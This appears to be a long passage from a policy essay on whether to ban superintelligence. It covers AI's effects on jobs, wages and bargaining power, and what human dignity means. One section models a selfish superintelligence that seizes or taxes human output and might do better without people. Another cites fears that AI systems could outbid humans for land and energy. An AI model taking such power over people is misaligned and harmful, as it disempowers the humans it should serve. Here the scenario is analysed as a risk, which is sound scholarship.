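The latest figures show no sign of mass unemployment. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that American unemployment fell to 4.03 per cent in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025, and that 80.7 per cent of people of prime working age had a job. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, but Berger considers this ordinary monthly noise. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. That period has several years left, but unemployment has not yet moved in that direction.

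*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that the effects may be appearing in hiring rather than in layoffs. An employer that needs fewer people can avoid the cost and unpleasantness of layoffs by not replacing those who leave. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year and thinks the layoffs are only delayed.

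Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than one American job in a thousand. The count may be too low, because many companies give no reason for their cuts, or too high, because AI is a more flattering explanation than weak sales. The investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat.

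The best evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026, to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the first group was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the second. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

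The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology firms and accounted for rising interest rates and remote work.

But the gap shrank when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern was weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. They therefore present their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They also found no widespread job displacement across the economy.

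Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment figures and did not find it. They used the Current Population Survey, the main American household survey of employment, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when most of that year's graduates were looking for work. The unemployment rate for this group did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

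The official rate generally counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it would miss graduates who had given up. Fairlie and Wu added those who wanted a job but were not searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026, though they found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

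These findings can all be true at once. A graduate who would have become a programmer but now sells insurance adds to the gap in the payroll study without ever being unemployed. This is the mildest form of displacement, because she still has a job, although perhaps a worse one than she trained for.

### How much paid work AI can do

The newest models still fall short of a professional standard on many real jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of those two newer models and four others, none of which met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

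The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

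In October 2025 the best system successfully completed 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, gave the top score as 16.1 per cent that month. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, but the best score had risen sixfold in nine months. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

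Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project, close to the $200 that a freelancer charged for the median project. On some projects, it might therefore have saved the client very little even when its work was good enough. Longer projects were not harder for the AI systems. They took minutes to finish some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

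Scores are higher on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where the best model passed 45.9 per cent of 122 professional tasks with results that can be checked.

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could replace a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in this and similar tests are well defined and largely self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and written it down, which is a large part of many jobs. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service.

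Physical work is further behind but may be catching up. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best system could reliably do 25 per cent of the tasks on five benchmarks in August and 43 per cent by November. Robots are still slow, and most tests on real robots remain unsolved. But general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in the ranking, ahead of systems designed specially for robots, so progress in office work may carry over to physical work sooner than many people expect.

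### The Senate staff's estimate of 97 million jobs

The most alarming official estimate, from the Senate staff report of October 2025, is that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, well over half the total, within ten years.

The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government database and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate whether machines could do each task within ten years fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. They gave each occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its other tasks and converted the ratings into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, which gave a total of 97 million displaced workers across all occupations. By this estimate, 89 per cent of fast-food and counter workers would lose their jobs, as would 64 per cent of accountants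 and 40 per cent of registered nurses.

Every step relies on a language model's opinions, and the staff describe no test of their accuracy. The conversion from tasks to jobs is an even bigger problem. If machines could do 40 per cent of a nurse's work, a hospital might employ 40 per cent fewer nurses, but it might also keep them all and give its patients more attention. In the earlier translation example, software took over three quarters of the work on each book, yet the agency needed a quarter more human work overall. A method like this one would have predicted that most translators would lose their jobs. The calculation leaves out growing demand and new jobs, so the lump-of-labour objection applies to it.

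Elsewhere in the report, the staff answer that objection by arguing that machines could take the new jobs too. But the estimate doesn't test this, because GPT-4.1 rated only tasks that people do today. The staff admit that nobody knows what will happen and present the figure as one possible future, in which companies automate aggressively. The figure is best read as a rough guess at how much of today's work machines might be able to do by 2035. The staff recommend direct remedies, such as a 32-hour week and a tax on robots, rather than a ban.

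### How likely is obsolescence?

The first premise, that superintelligence would cause the harm or a serious risk of it, is easy to accept for job displacement. Employers already seem to be hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, even though the systems they use still fail most freelance projects, and a superintelligence could do far more of the work. But this does little to support a ban, because a cheap AI remote worker like System A could displace many of the same people first.

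Employment figures from 2026 can neither confirm nor rule out obsolescence. People are still better than machines at many tasks, so we can infer little from low unemployment now about a world in which they are better at hardly any. The prediction has to rest on theory, which depends on several conditions. Machines must be able to do new tasks as well as old ones, which for mental work follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. Robots must become good enough for most physical work, which the progress of the past few months makes more believable. Computing must become cheap compared with land and energy, and customers must not want much work from other people. Nobody has shown that either of the last two conditions will be met, but neither is far-fetched. Obsolescence is therefore a serious risk, which is all the first premise requires, but these conditions are too uncertain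 to make it the expected result.

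## Ownership, bargaining power and economic disempowerment

AI could make a country far richer and still leave most of its people worse off, because the new income would go first to the owners of the machines. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". Governments could tax the owners and share out the money, but some researchers doubt that they would keep doing so, because people whose work nobody needs have little power to demand it. This loss of bargaining power is called economic disempowerment.

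### Who would receive the income

Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which workers receive 60 as wages and the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and shares, receive 40. This is close to the split in the United States, where labour's share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Now suppose AI triples national income while labour's share falls to 5 per cent.

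| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 5% |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |

With a constant population, average income triples while wage income falls to a quarter of its old level. Restrepo proves that, under certain conditions, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. The example therefore requires one of those conditions to fail, perhaps because workers and machines compete for land. By contrast, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in today's economy would raise average wages while lowering labour's share of income.

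On paper, a tax could easily make up for the lost wages. Taxing the owners' 285 at about 16 per cent would raise the 45 that wage earners need to get back to their old income, and would leave the owners with 240, six times what they had before. A tax of about 58 per cent would restore labour's 60 per cent share and give both groups three times their old income. Either tax would come on top of existing taxes and might reduce output somewhat, but the country could clearly afford it.

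Nobody would need the tax if everyone owned the same amount of capital, since each person would gain more as an owner than they lost as a worker. But ownership is very uneven. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth and 42 per cent own no shares. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is property, typically a home, which is of little use for making chips or robots.

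The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push it to about 0.95 unless policy prevents this. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

In their view, large fortunes did not have this effect in the past because machines needed workers to operate them. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and labor became more valuable. Robots that can use the hammers without workers would end this correction.

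How easily a government could collect the tax depends on what the owners own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which nearly all income eventually goes to physical capital such as chips and robots, because software can be copied to any number of machines but somebody has to build each machine. Tax inspectors can find a data centre, although its owner may build the next one abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the lasting surplus as rent on AI software instead. A company can move that income between countries, and in this model ordinary corporate taxes and robot taxes capture almost none of it.

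### Why the sharing might stop

The argument that redistribution would not last has four steps:

1. Employers and states depend on ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. That dependence helped people win wages, votes and welfare.
3. Full automation would end it.
4. People would then have little power to make owners and governments keep sharing.

Therefore, nobody should rely on a promise to redistribute the wealth from automation, even if the politicians who make it are sincere.

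Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies have two reasons to look after people. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power, through elections or revolt. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. A software company gives its engineers free meals and laundry because they might otherwise leave for a competitor. If AI did the engineers' work, the company could drop these perks, and the government would have less reason to pay for schools.

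Kulveit and colleagues add that this could happen without anyone intending it. A firm replaces its staff to keep up with its rivals, and a ministry replaces its officials because software is faster. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they remove the people institutions used to depend on. They call this gradual disempowerment. In its milder form, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In its severe form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can no longer meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the severe form could end in extinction, but even the milder form would be economic disempowerment.

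A general strike today would stop nearly everything, because trucks, hospitals and power stations need people to run them, so workers can threaten to destroy much more income than they earn. In a fully automated economy like Restrepo's, where human work only adds to what machines produce, production by machines would continue. In the example above, a strike by every worker would cost 15 out of 300, all of it the strikers' own wages. The loss would be limited to their wages even if those wages were high, so people could lose their bargaining power without becoming poor.

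Redistribution would not restore this power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it could even strengthen the state's hold over its citizens. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, whereas one that taxes AI companies to pay citizens an income can threaten to stop the payments.

### Whether people have power because they are useful

Some historical evidence supports the idea. Drago and Laine cite research on how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the elite's chariots, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that modern states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

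Economically useful people have often had very little power. The cotton plantations of the American South could not have operated without enslaved workers, who had no political rights. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work and cannot vote. Being useful seems to give power mainly to people who are free to refuse work and can organise with others who refuse.

People can also have power and support without working. Pensioners receive a large part of public spending in rich democracies, and politicians compete for their votes. A defender of the argument can reply that people of working age pay for pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. That reply works well for pensions but is less convincing for people with severe disabilities who have never worked and never will. Their support seems to rest largely on compassion and on the belief that they have a right to it.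 A fully automated society could support everyone for the same reasons, but it would have to rely on those motives far more heavily, and for most of the population instead of a minority.

### The comparison with oil states

Countries that depend on oil or minerals offer the closest thing to a test. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they get most of their income as rent from a resource and need little tax from their citizens. They tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine call the AI equivalent the "intelligence curse". They expect governments that depend on taxes from AI companies to neglect their people, as many oil states do.

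Oil states differ widely, however, in how much their citizens benefit. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies that earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, overlooks this variation and wrongly lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

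The comparison of the two countries comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. According to Drago and Laine, Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats in oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Oman's good record supports the argument, because its ruler shared the money under pressure. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They add that a ruler who gives in can return to repression later.

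Norway is a better counterexample. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen, and ordinary Norwegians have benefited greatly. The country was a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest civil service long before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would begin full automation with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

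But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue. The state still needs its citizens to pay most of its taxes and to staff its army and civil service. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it depends on its people, but no country has yet stopped depending on them, so we don't know whether it would still share. AI could also tempt rulers to neglect their people more than oil does, because it would not run out. Even a selfish ruler of an oil state has some reason to prepare the population for other work, since the wells will eventually run dry.

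### Votes, customers and shares

An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and an electorate without wages would have good reason to vote for redistribution. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about the legal status of AI agents, answers fears of disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

But somebody has to make a government obey the vote. Today, a president who ignored an election would need officials to carry out his orders and soldiers to protect him, and they could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automating government offices, police and armies would remove this check. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians. Votes do protect people, but most reliably while the state still needs people to enforce its decisions.

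Customers also appear to have some power, since companies cannot sell to people who have no money, but this gives an individual company little reason to keep its staff. In an economy of ten equal firms, a firm that dismisses its workers saves all their wages but bears only about a tenth of the resulting fall in sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that firms would automate less if they gave workers part of their profits, but still more than is good for them collectively. This would be true even if they gave away all their profits, unless the workers spent all of that money in the same sector. In the long run, companies might not need ordinary customers. Drago and Laine suggest that they could trade with each other and with wealthy owners, some of whom might, for example, want to colonise Mars.

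Broad share ownership is more promising. If every citizen held an equal, unsellable stake in the country's chips and robots, their income would automatically grow with the economy. Growiec and colleagues suspect that this would be more durable than a tax-funded basic income, because the owners of the machines would lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. But a share is a legal right, worth little if the state stops enforcing it. Owning capital may also not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues note that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite their strong position at the start of the industrial revolution.

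People could try to secure these rights while they still have bargaining power, and *Position* calls for taxes on AI to be in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people are likely to fight back. He criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and for including only the feedback that makes things worse. The bills to ban superintelligence are an example of such opposition.

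Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance but expect companies to use their economic power to overcome it. Jedlička is right that this outcome is not inevitable. Still, an early victory would help later generations only if later governments upheld it, and those governments might have much less to fear from their citizens.

### Whether a dominant AI would want people to prosper

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) gives a reason to hope that even a selfish superintelligence would leave people some of what they produce. He imagines one that cares nothing about people, wants their zinc to make paperclips and is too strong for any government to punish. If it seized all the zinc, people would have little reason to produce more. If it took only part, as a tax, they would keep producing zinc and it could tax them again.

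Let *S* be what the AI gains in the year it seizes everything, *T* what it would gain every year from taxation, and *s* what it can still take in each year after a seizure. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values zinc next year compared with zinc now. The AI does better by taxing if

*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, for example, the AI prefers to tax as long as *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson thinks that a machine with no natural lifespan would probably be patient enough.

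He adds that if there were several rival superintelligences, people could move to whichever took the least, so each would have a reason to take less. And if an AI had only one opportunity to take the zinc, people could produce just enough for themselves until it paid them in advance for more.

The same reasoning would apply to a few people who owned all the machines. But it assumes that whoever is in charge values what humans produce, and full automation makes that doubtful. Thompson defends the assumption using comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. However, people also use land and energy. Suppose the AI, after seizing everything, could put robots on the same land and gain 50 a year instead of 10. Then *δ* would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible, so even the most patient AI would do better without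 the people.

Thompson briefly discusses an AI that does not need human output, and suggests that people might be able to pay it not to harm them. It is hard to see what they could offer. Even if the AI does need human output, his model protects people only as far as needed to keep them productive, under a ruler they cannot remove. He accepts that the ruler might enslave them and provide healthcare and education to increase their output. They would be better off than if they starved, but still completely disempowered.

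### Full automation without superintelligence

The bargaining-power argument is the best economic reason for a ban, because it explains why milder measures might fail. If redistribution depends on people's leverage, a government should not let machines destroy that leverage and then count on redistribution. A ban that kept human work valuable would also preserve the bargaining power people need to defend it, whereas a basic income would not preserve the power needed to defend the income. Norway and the treatment of people who cannot work give some reason to think that sharing could last without leverage, but neither comes close to proving it, and a mistake could be very hard to reverse.

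The argument's main proponents nevertheless propose other remedies. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to put it under individual users' control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting what property AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard such restrictions mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. O'Neill and colleagues, who blame the economic system more than the technology, would treat AI as a commons.

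The argument also doesn't depend on superintelligence. Drago and Laine's version requires only "labor-replacing AI", which does the vast majority of paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. Kulveit and colleagues think many small advances could be enough. As with obsolescence, cheap machines that only matched people at every task would suffice. A government might stop needing human soldiers even earlier, once it had good enough drones and surveillance.

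A ban would help most if it left people with some essential work. In Growiec and colleagues' model, when AI can do some essential tasks but not others, workers move to the remaining ones. Their work then limits the output of the whole economy, so it becomes valuable, and labour's share of income eventually recovers. That share falls to zero only when machines can do every essential task. People might therefore keep considerable bargaining power in a world with System A, the cheap remote worker, even if the transition were painful. A law that stopped AI at that point could protect them, but one that banned only AI that significantly outperforms everyone might not, because human-level machines could already have taken the last essential tasks. The "match or exceed" wording in Sanders and Casar's summary suits this purpose better.

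Supporters of banning only superintelligence could reply that the last tasks left to humans, especially physical ones, will be too hard to automate without a superintelligence to design the robots. That may be true, but robots have been improving quickly without one.

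## Human dignity as a ground for prohibition

Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence think it would be degrading to live among machines that did everything better. They would object even if their country shared the income from automation fairly and its citizens kept every political right they have now. Their objection is about dignity, but people use that word to mean several different things, and superintelligence threatens only some of them.

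### Three meanings of dignity

Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, describes all human beings as "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Dignity here means equal worth. A newborn baby and a man in a coma have as much of it as a surgeon, so it can't depend on ability. No machine, however capable, can therefore lower it. People who torture or enslave a woman violate her equal worth, but she still has it, which is why they are wronging her.

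Dignity can also mean social standing, the respect that a person actually receives. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) that modern societies extended to everyone the high rank that nobles once held. People can lose their standing, but not their equal worth. A factory foreman whose neighbours all used to greet him may find that they ignore him a year after the factory closes.

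Finally, living with dignity can mean living a life one can respect oneself for, perhaps because one is good at something or somebody relies on one's help. A person can lose this self-respect while her neighbours still think highly of her.

Superintelligence could plausibly damage people's standing and self-respect. It could also help some people violate the equal worth of others, for example by running a police state. Any dignity-based argument for a ban has to rely on one of these harms.

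### Work as part of dignity

The dignity argument that trade unions and churches make most often is about work:

1. Work is an essential part of a life with dignity.
2. Superintelligence would end the need for most people's work.

Therefore, superintelligence would take away an essential part of most people's dignity.

In its supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute states the first premise by calling work "an essential element of human dignity". It asks for eight kinds of policy, including stronger bargaining rights, better training and a voice for workers in AI research, but none is a ban. The institute supports the spirit of the declaration's principles, one of which is the prohibition, but it uses dignity to argue for labour law. It also seems to doubt the second premise, since it says that AI does not supersede the knowledge and hands-on work that many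 jobs require.

Catholic teaching gives a fuller account of why work matters. In his 1981 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) *Laborem Exercens*, Pope John Paul II wrote that people become "more a human being" through work. He thought the value of work came mainly from the person doing it and only secondarily from what they produced. On this view, a carpenter's work still has value even if a machine makes better chairs.

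John Paul II counted any human activity as work, whether manual or intellectual. By that definition, people would lose their jobs in a fully automated economy but could still work, for example by raising children, growing vegetables or making chairs. That is comforting, but it also weakens the argument for a ban.

A defender of the argument can reply that people want others to need what they do. If the carpenter's neighbours can get better chairs for almost nothing, they may still accept one of his, but as a favour to him. He could go on making chairs without contributing anything they need. This is the best version of the argument, and it concerns self-respect and standing, not equal worth. Tying equal worth to usefulness would mean denying it to people too ill or disabled to work.

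### What happens to people without jobs

For almost a century, psychologists and economists have studied people who lose their jobs. In 1931 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues went to Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. About three quarters of its 478 families lived on unemployment relief. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many books from the local library as they had two years earlier, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Many of the men could hardly say what they had done all morning.

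The women coped better with their days because they still had households to run. The researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. This supports the view that unpaid work can give life structure, although some of the women said they longed to return to the mill, and not only for the money.

The villagers were also very poor, so we cannot know from Marienthal how they would have felt with a good income. Paul and Moser (2009) later combined more than 300 studies in *Unemployment impairs mental health* and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, against 16 per cent of those with jobs. Studies that followed the same people over time showed that their mental health fell when they lost a job and improved when they found one, so the gap is not only due to unhappy people being more likely to be out of work. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Winkelmann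 and Winkelmann (1998) used German survey data and concluded that lost income explained only a small part of the fall in life satisfaction.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest test, an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. One group received paid work, another received about the same amount of money without work, and a third received neither, for comparison. Paid work improved well-being substantially more than the money alone did. When offered the chance to continue for a while without pay, 66 per cent of the workers were willing.

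Most retired people do not seem humiliated by having no job, which is a problem for the view that people need jobs. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed Germans into retirement. Those who had been working were on average about as satisfied with their lives after retiring as before. Those who had been unemployed for a long time became more satisfied, although their daily lives had changed little. They had only left a group whose members are supposed to have a job, so a large part of the harm of unemployment seems to be the loss of social standing.

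If that is right, universal obsolescence might hurt less than unemployment does today, since nobody would look down on a person for being jobless if everyone was. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) offers some support for this, finding in British data that unemployed people were less unhappy when many of those around them were unemployed too. But Marienthal was miserable even though nearly everyone there was out of work.

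Retirement may also be a poor guide to a life without any work, because a 20-year-old whom nobody has ever needed can't look back on forty years of being useful, as a pensioner can. No whole generation has lived this way, so researchers can't study how its members would feel.

The evidence therefore makes the harm credible but doesn't show that it would be permanent. It also suggests a milder remedy than a ban, which is to share out the remaining work in small amounts. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) studied about 70,000 British adults and found that eight hours of paid work a week, or less, was enough for the full benefit to mental health. If no work were left, a country could create some, as the researchers in Bangladesh did, though people might not respect themselves for doing jobs they knew a machine could do better. Even if a state could support people without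 work, they might not feel they had a place in it.

### Treating people as replaceable

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is the source of much modern thinking about dignity. Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, that is, as a tool for our own purposes. He also distinguished dignity from price. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. The declaration's complaint about a "race to replace" fits this distinction closely, and one could turn it into an argument:

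1. It violates people's dignity to treat them merely as means.
2. An employer who discards workers as soon as a machine is cheaper treats them merely as means.
3. Superintelligence would let employers do this to nearly everybody.

Therefore, superintelligence would lead to violations of nearly everybody's dignity.

The second premise is the weak point. Kant allowed people to use each other's services. A woman who hires a plumber uses him as a means, but not *merely* as a means, because he has agreed to the job and she pays him for it. If she later buys a robot and stops calling him, she is no longer using him at all. She has replaced his labour, which had a price, but he remains irreplaceable as a person.

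A defender could say that how employers dismiss people matters. A company that dismisses a loyal employee of thirty years with an hour's notice does seem to treat her as a worn-out part, but notice periods and severance pay would deal with that.

The argument is stronger when it concerns how companies build the machines. If a firm trains a model on a translator's life's work without asking her and then sells the model to her clients, it has used her as a means to an end she never accepted. This has already happened to many writers and artists. The natural remedy is to require consent and payment, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's list includes copyright protection. A ban on superintelligence would leave the firm free to train a less capable model in the same way.

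Kant's principle can also count against a ban. A patient whose cure came too late because of the ban could complain that legislators had sacrificed her to protect other people's self-respect.

### Machines that surpass everyone

Work and replacement would trouble people long before machines reached superintelligence. The next argument concerns superintelligence in particular:

1. Humanity's standing rests partly on human beings' being the most capable beings that we know of.
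2. Superintelligence would be more capable than any human being at essentially every cognitive task.

Therefore, superintelligence would lower humanity's standing.

The second premise is true by definition, which also makes this argument fit a ban on superintelligence much better than the others do. A cheap remote worker like System A could take millions of jobs without surpassing the best mathematicians and novelists. A ban that worked would prevent the machine that surpasses them all.

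The first premise is the problem, because a person's standing usually depends on how others compare her with other people. Cranes can lift more than weightlifters, but nobody thinks less of weightlifters for that. Losing to machines can still hurt, as it did in the game of Go. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players ever, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals kept playing and improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that people made better and more original decisions once they could learn from machines.

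Go players could still be proud of other things, whereas a superintelligence would leave very few areas in which anyone could be the best, so their experience may not tell us much. But hardly anyone is the best at anything now. A village doctor is proud of looking after her patients well, and it doesn't bother her that there are better doctors in Boston. It might bother her if her patients could consult one of them for free at any hour, but she would then be suffering because nobody needed her, and the argument about work already covers that harm.

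In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) goes further and argues that even calling any such machine "superhuman" is a mistake. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, who has since signed the Statement, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She agrees with him that governments urgently need to control powerful AI, but objects that the word reduces a human being to a performer of tasks, and so devalues people before any machine has replaced them.

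Vallor's criticism applies to some supporters of a ban as much as to the companies. The Statement compares machines and people only by how well they perform cognitive tasks, which is a reasonable way to identify a dangerous technology. But someone who concludes that humanity would become second-rate has accepted that performing tasks is what makes human beings matter. AI can do much more now than when Vallor wrote, but her point still holds because it rests on her view that machines do not experience anything. It would be in doubt only if AI systems turned out to be conscious.

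The best reply to Vallor is that standing depends on how people actually judge each other, and they often judge by performance. Pope Leo XIV complained in September that societies judge lives "according to the criterion of efficiency" and discard those who no longer seem productive (Stanciuc 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*). If so, superintelligence could deprive nearly everyone of their standing, even though performance was the wrong standard.

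A ban would still leave people judged by what they can do. Able people would keep the standing they get from outperforming machines, while people with intellectual disabilities would remain as badly off as before. Leo answered that a person's worth doesn't depend on what they can do. A society that really believed this would have little to fear from being surpassed by machines, but living by that belief is much harder than stating it.

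### Decisions about life and liberty

The last argument is about what people would let the machines decide:

1. Anyone facing a decision about their life or liberty deserves a decision-maker who understands what is at stake and can answer for the outcome.
2. A machine can do neither.
3. Superintelligence would lead governments to hand over many such decisions.

Therefore, superintelligence would lead governments to violate people's dignity.

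Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represented the Holy See at talks on autonomous weapons, gave a version of the second premise. The Catholic Herald (2025) reports that he distinguished a "choice", which a computer program can make, from a "decision", a human act that includes weighing ethical considerations such as dignity. On this view, a program can choose which of two men to release from prison, but only a human can decide to release him.

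The obvious objection is that a machine may make better decisions than a human. Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners who could safely go home and wrongly keeps 200 of them in prison, while a machine would keep only 50. Relying on the board then keeps 150 more people in prison. Those people might reasonably think that going home would do more for their dignity than having a human refuse them parole.

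Still, a prisoner can speak to the board's members, demand their reasons and hold them responsible. If a machine makes a mistake, he may find nobody to blame. These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but a law can require that without banning the machine. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse purely automated decisions that have legal effects. The declaration's looser principle is only that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions".

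Rules on human oversight could become a formality if the machine were far better than the official supervising it. An official who followed its advice would rarely have to explain herself, while one who overruled it and was wrong might lose her job, so she would soon approve whatever it recommended. This is a serious problem, and a supporter of a ban can fairly claim that people will keep making real decisions only if no machine is so clearly superior.

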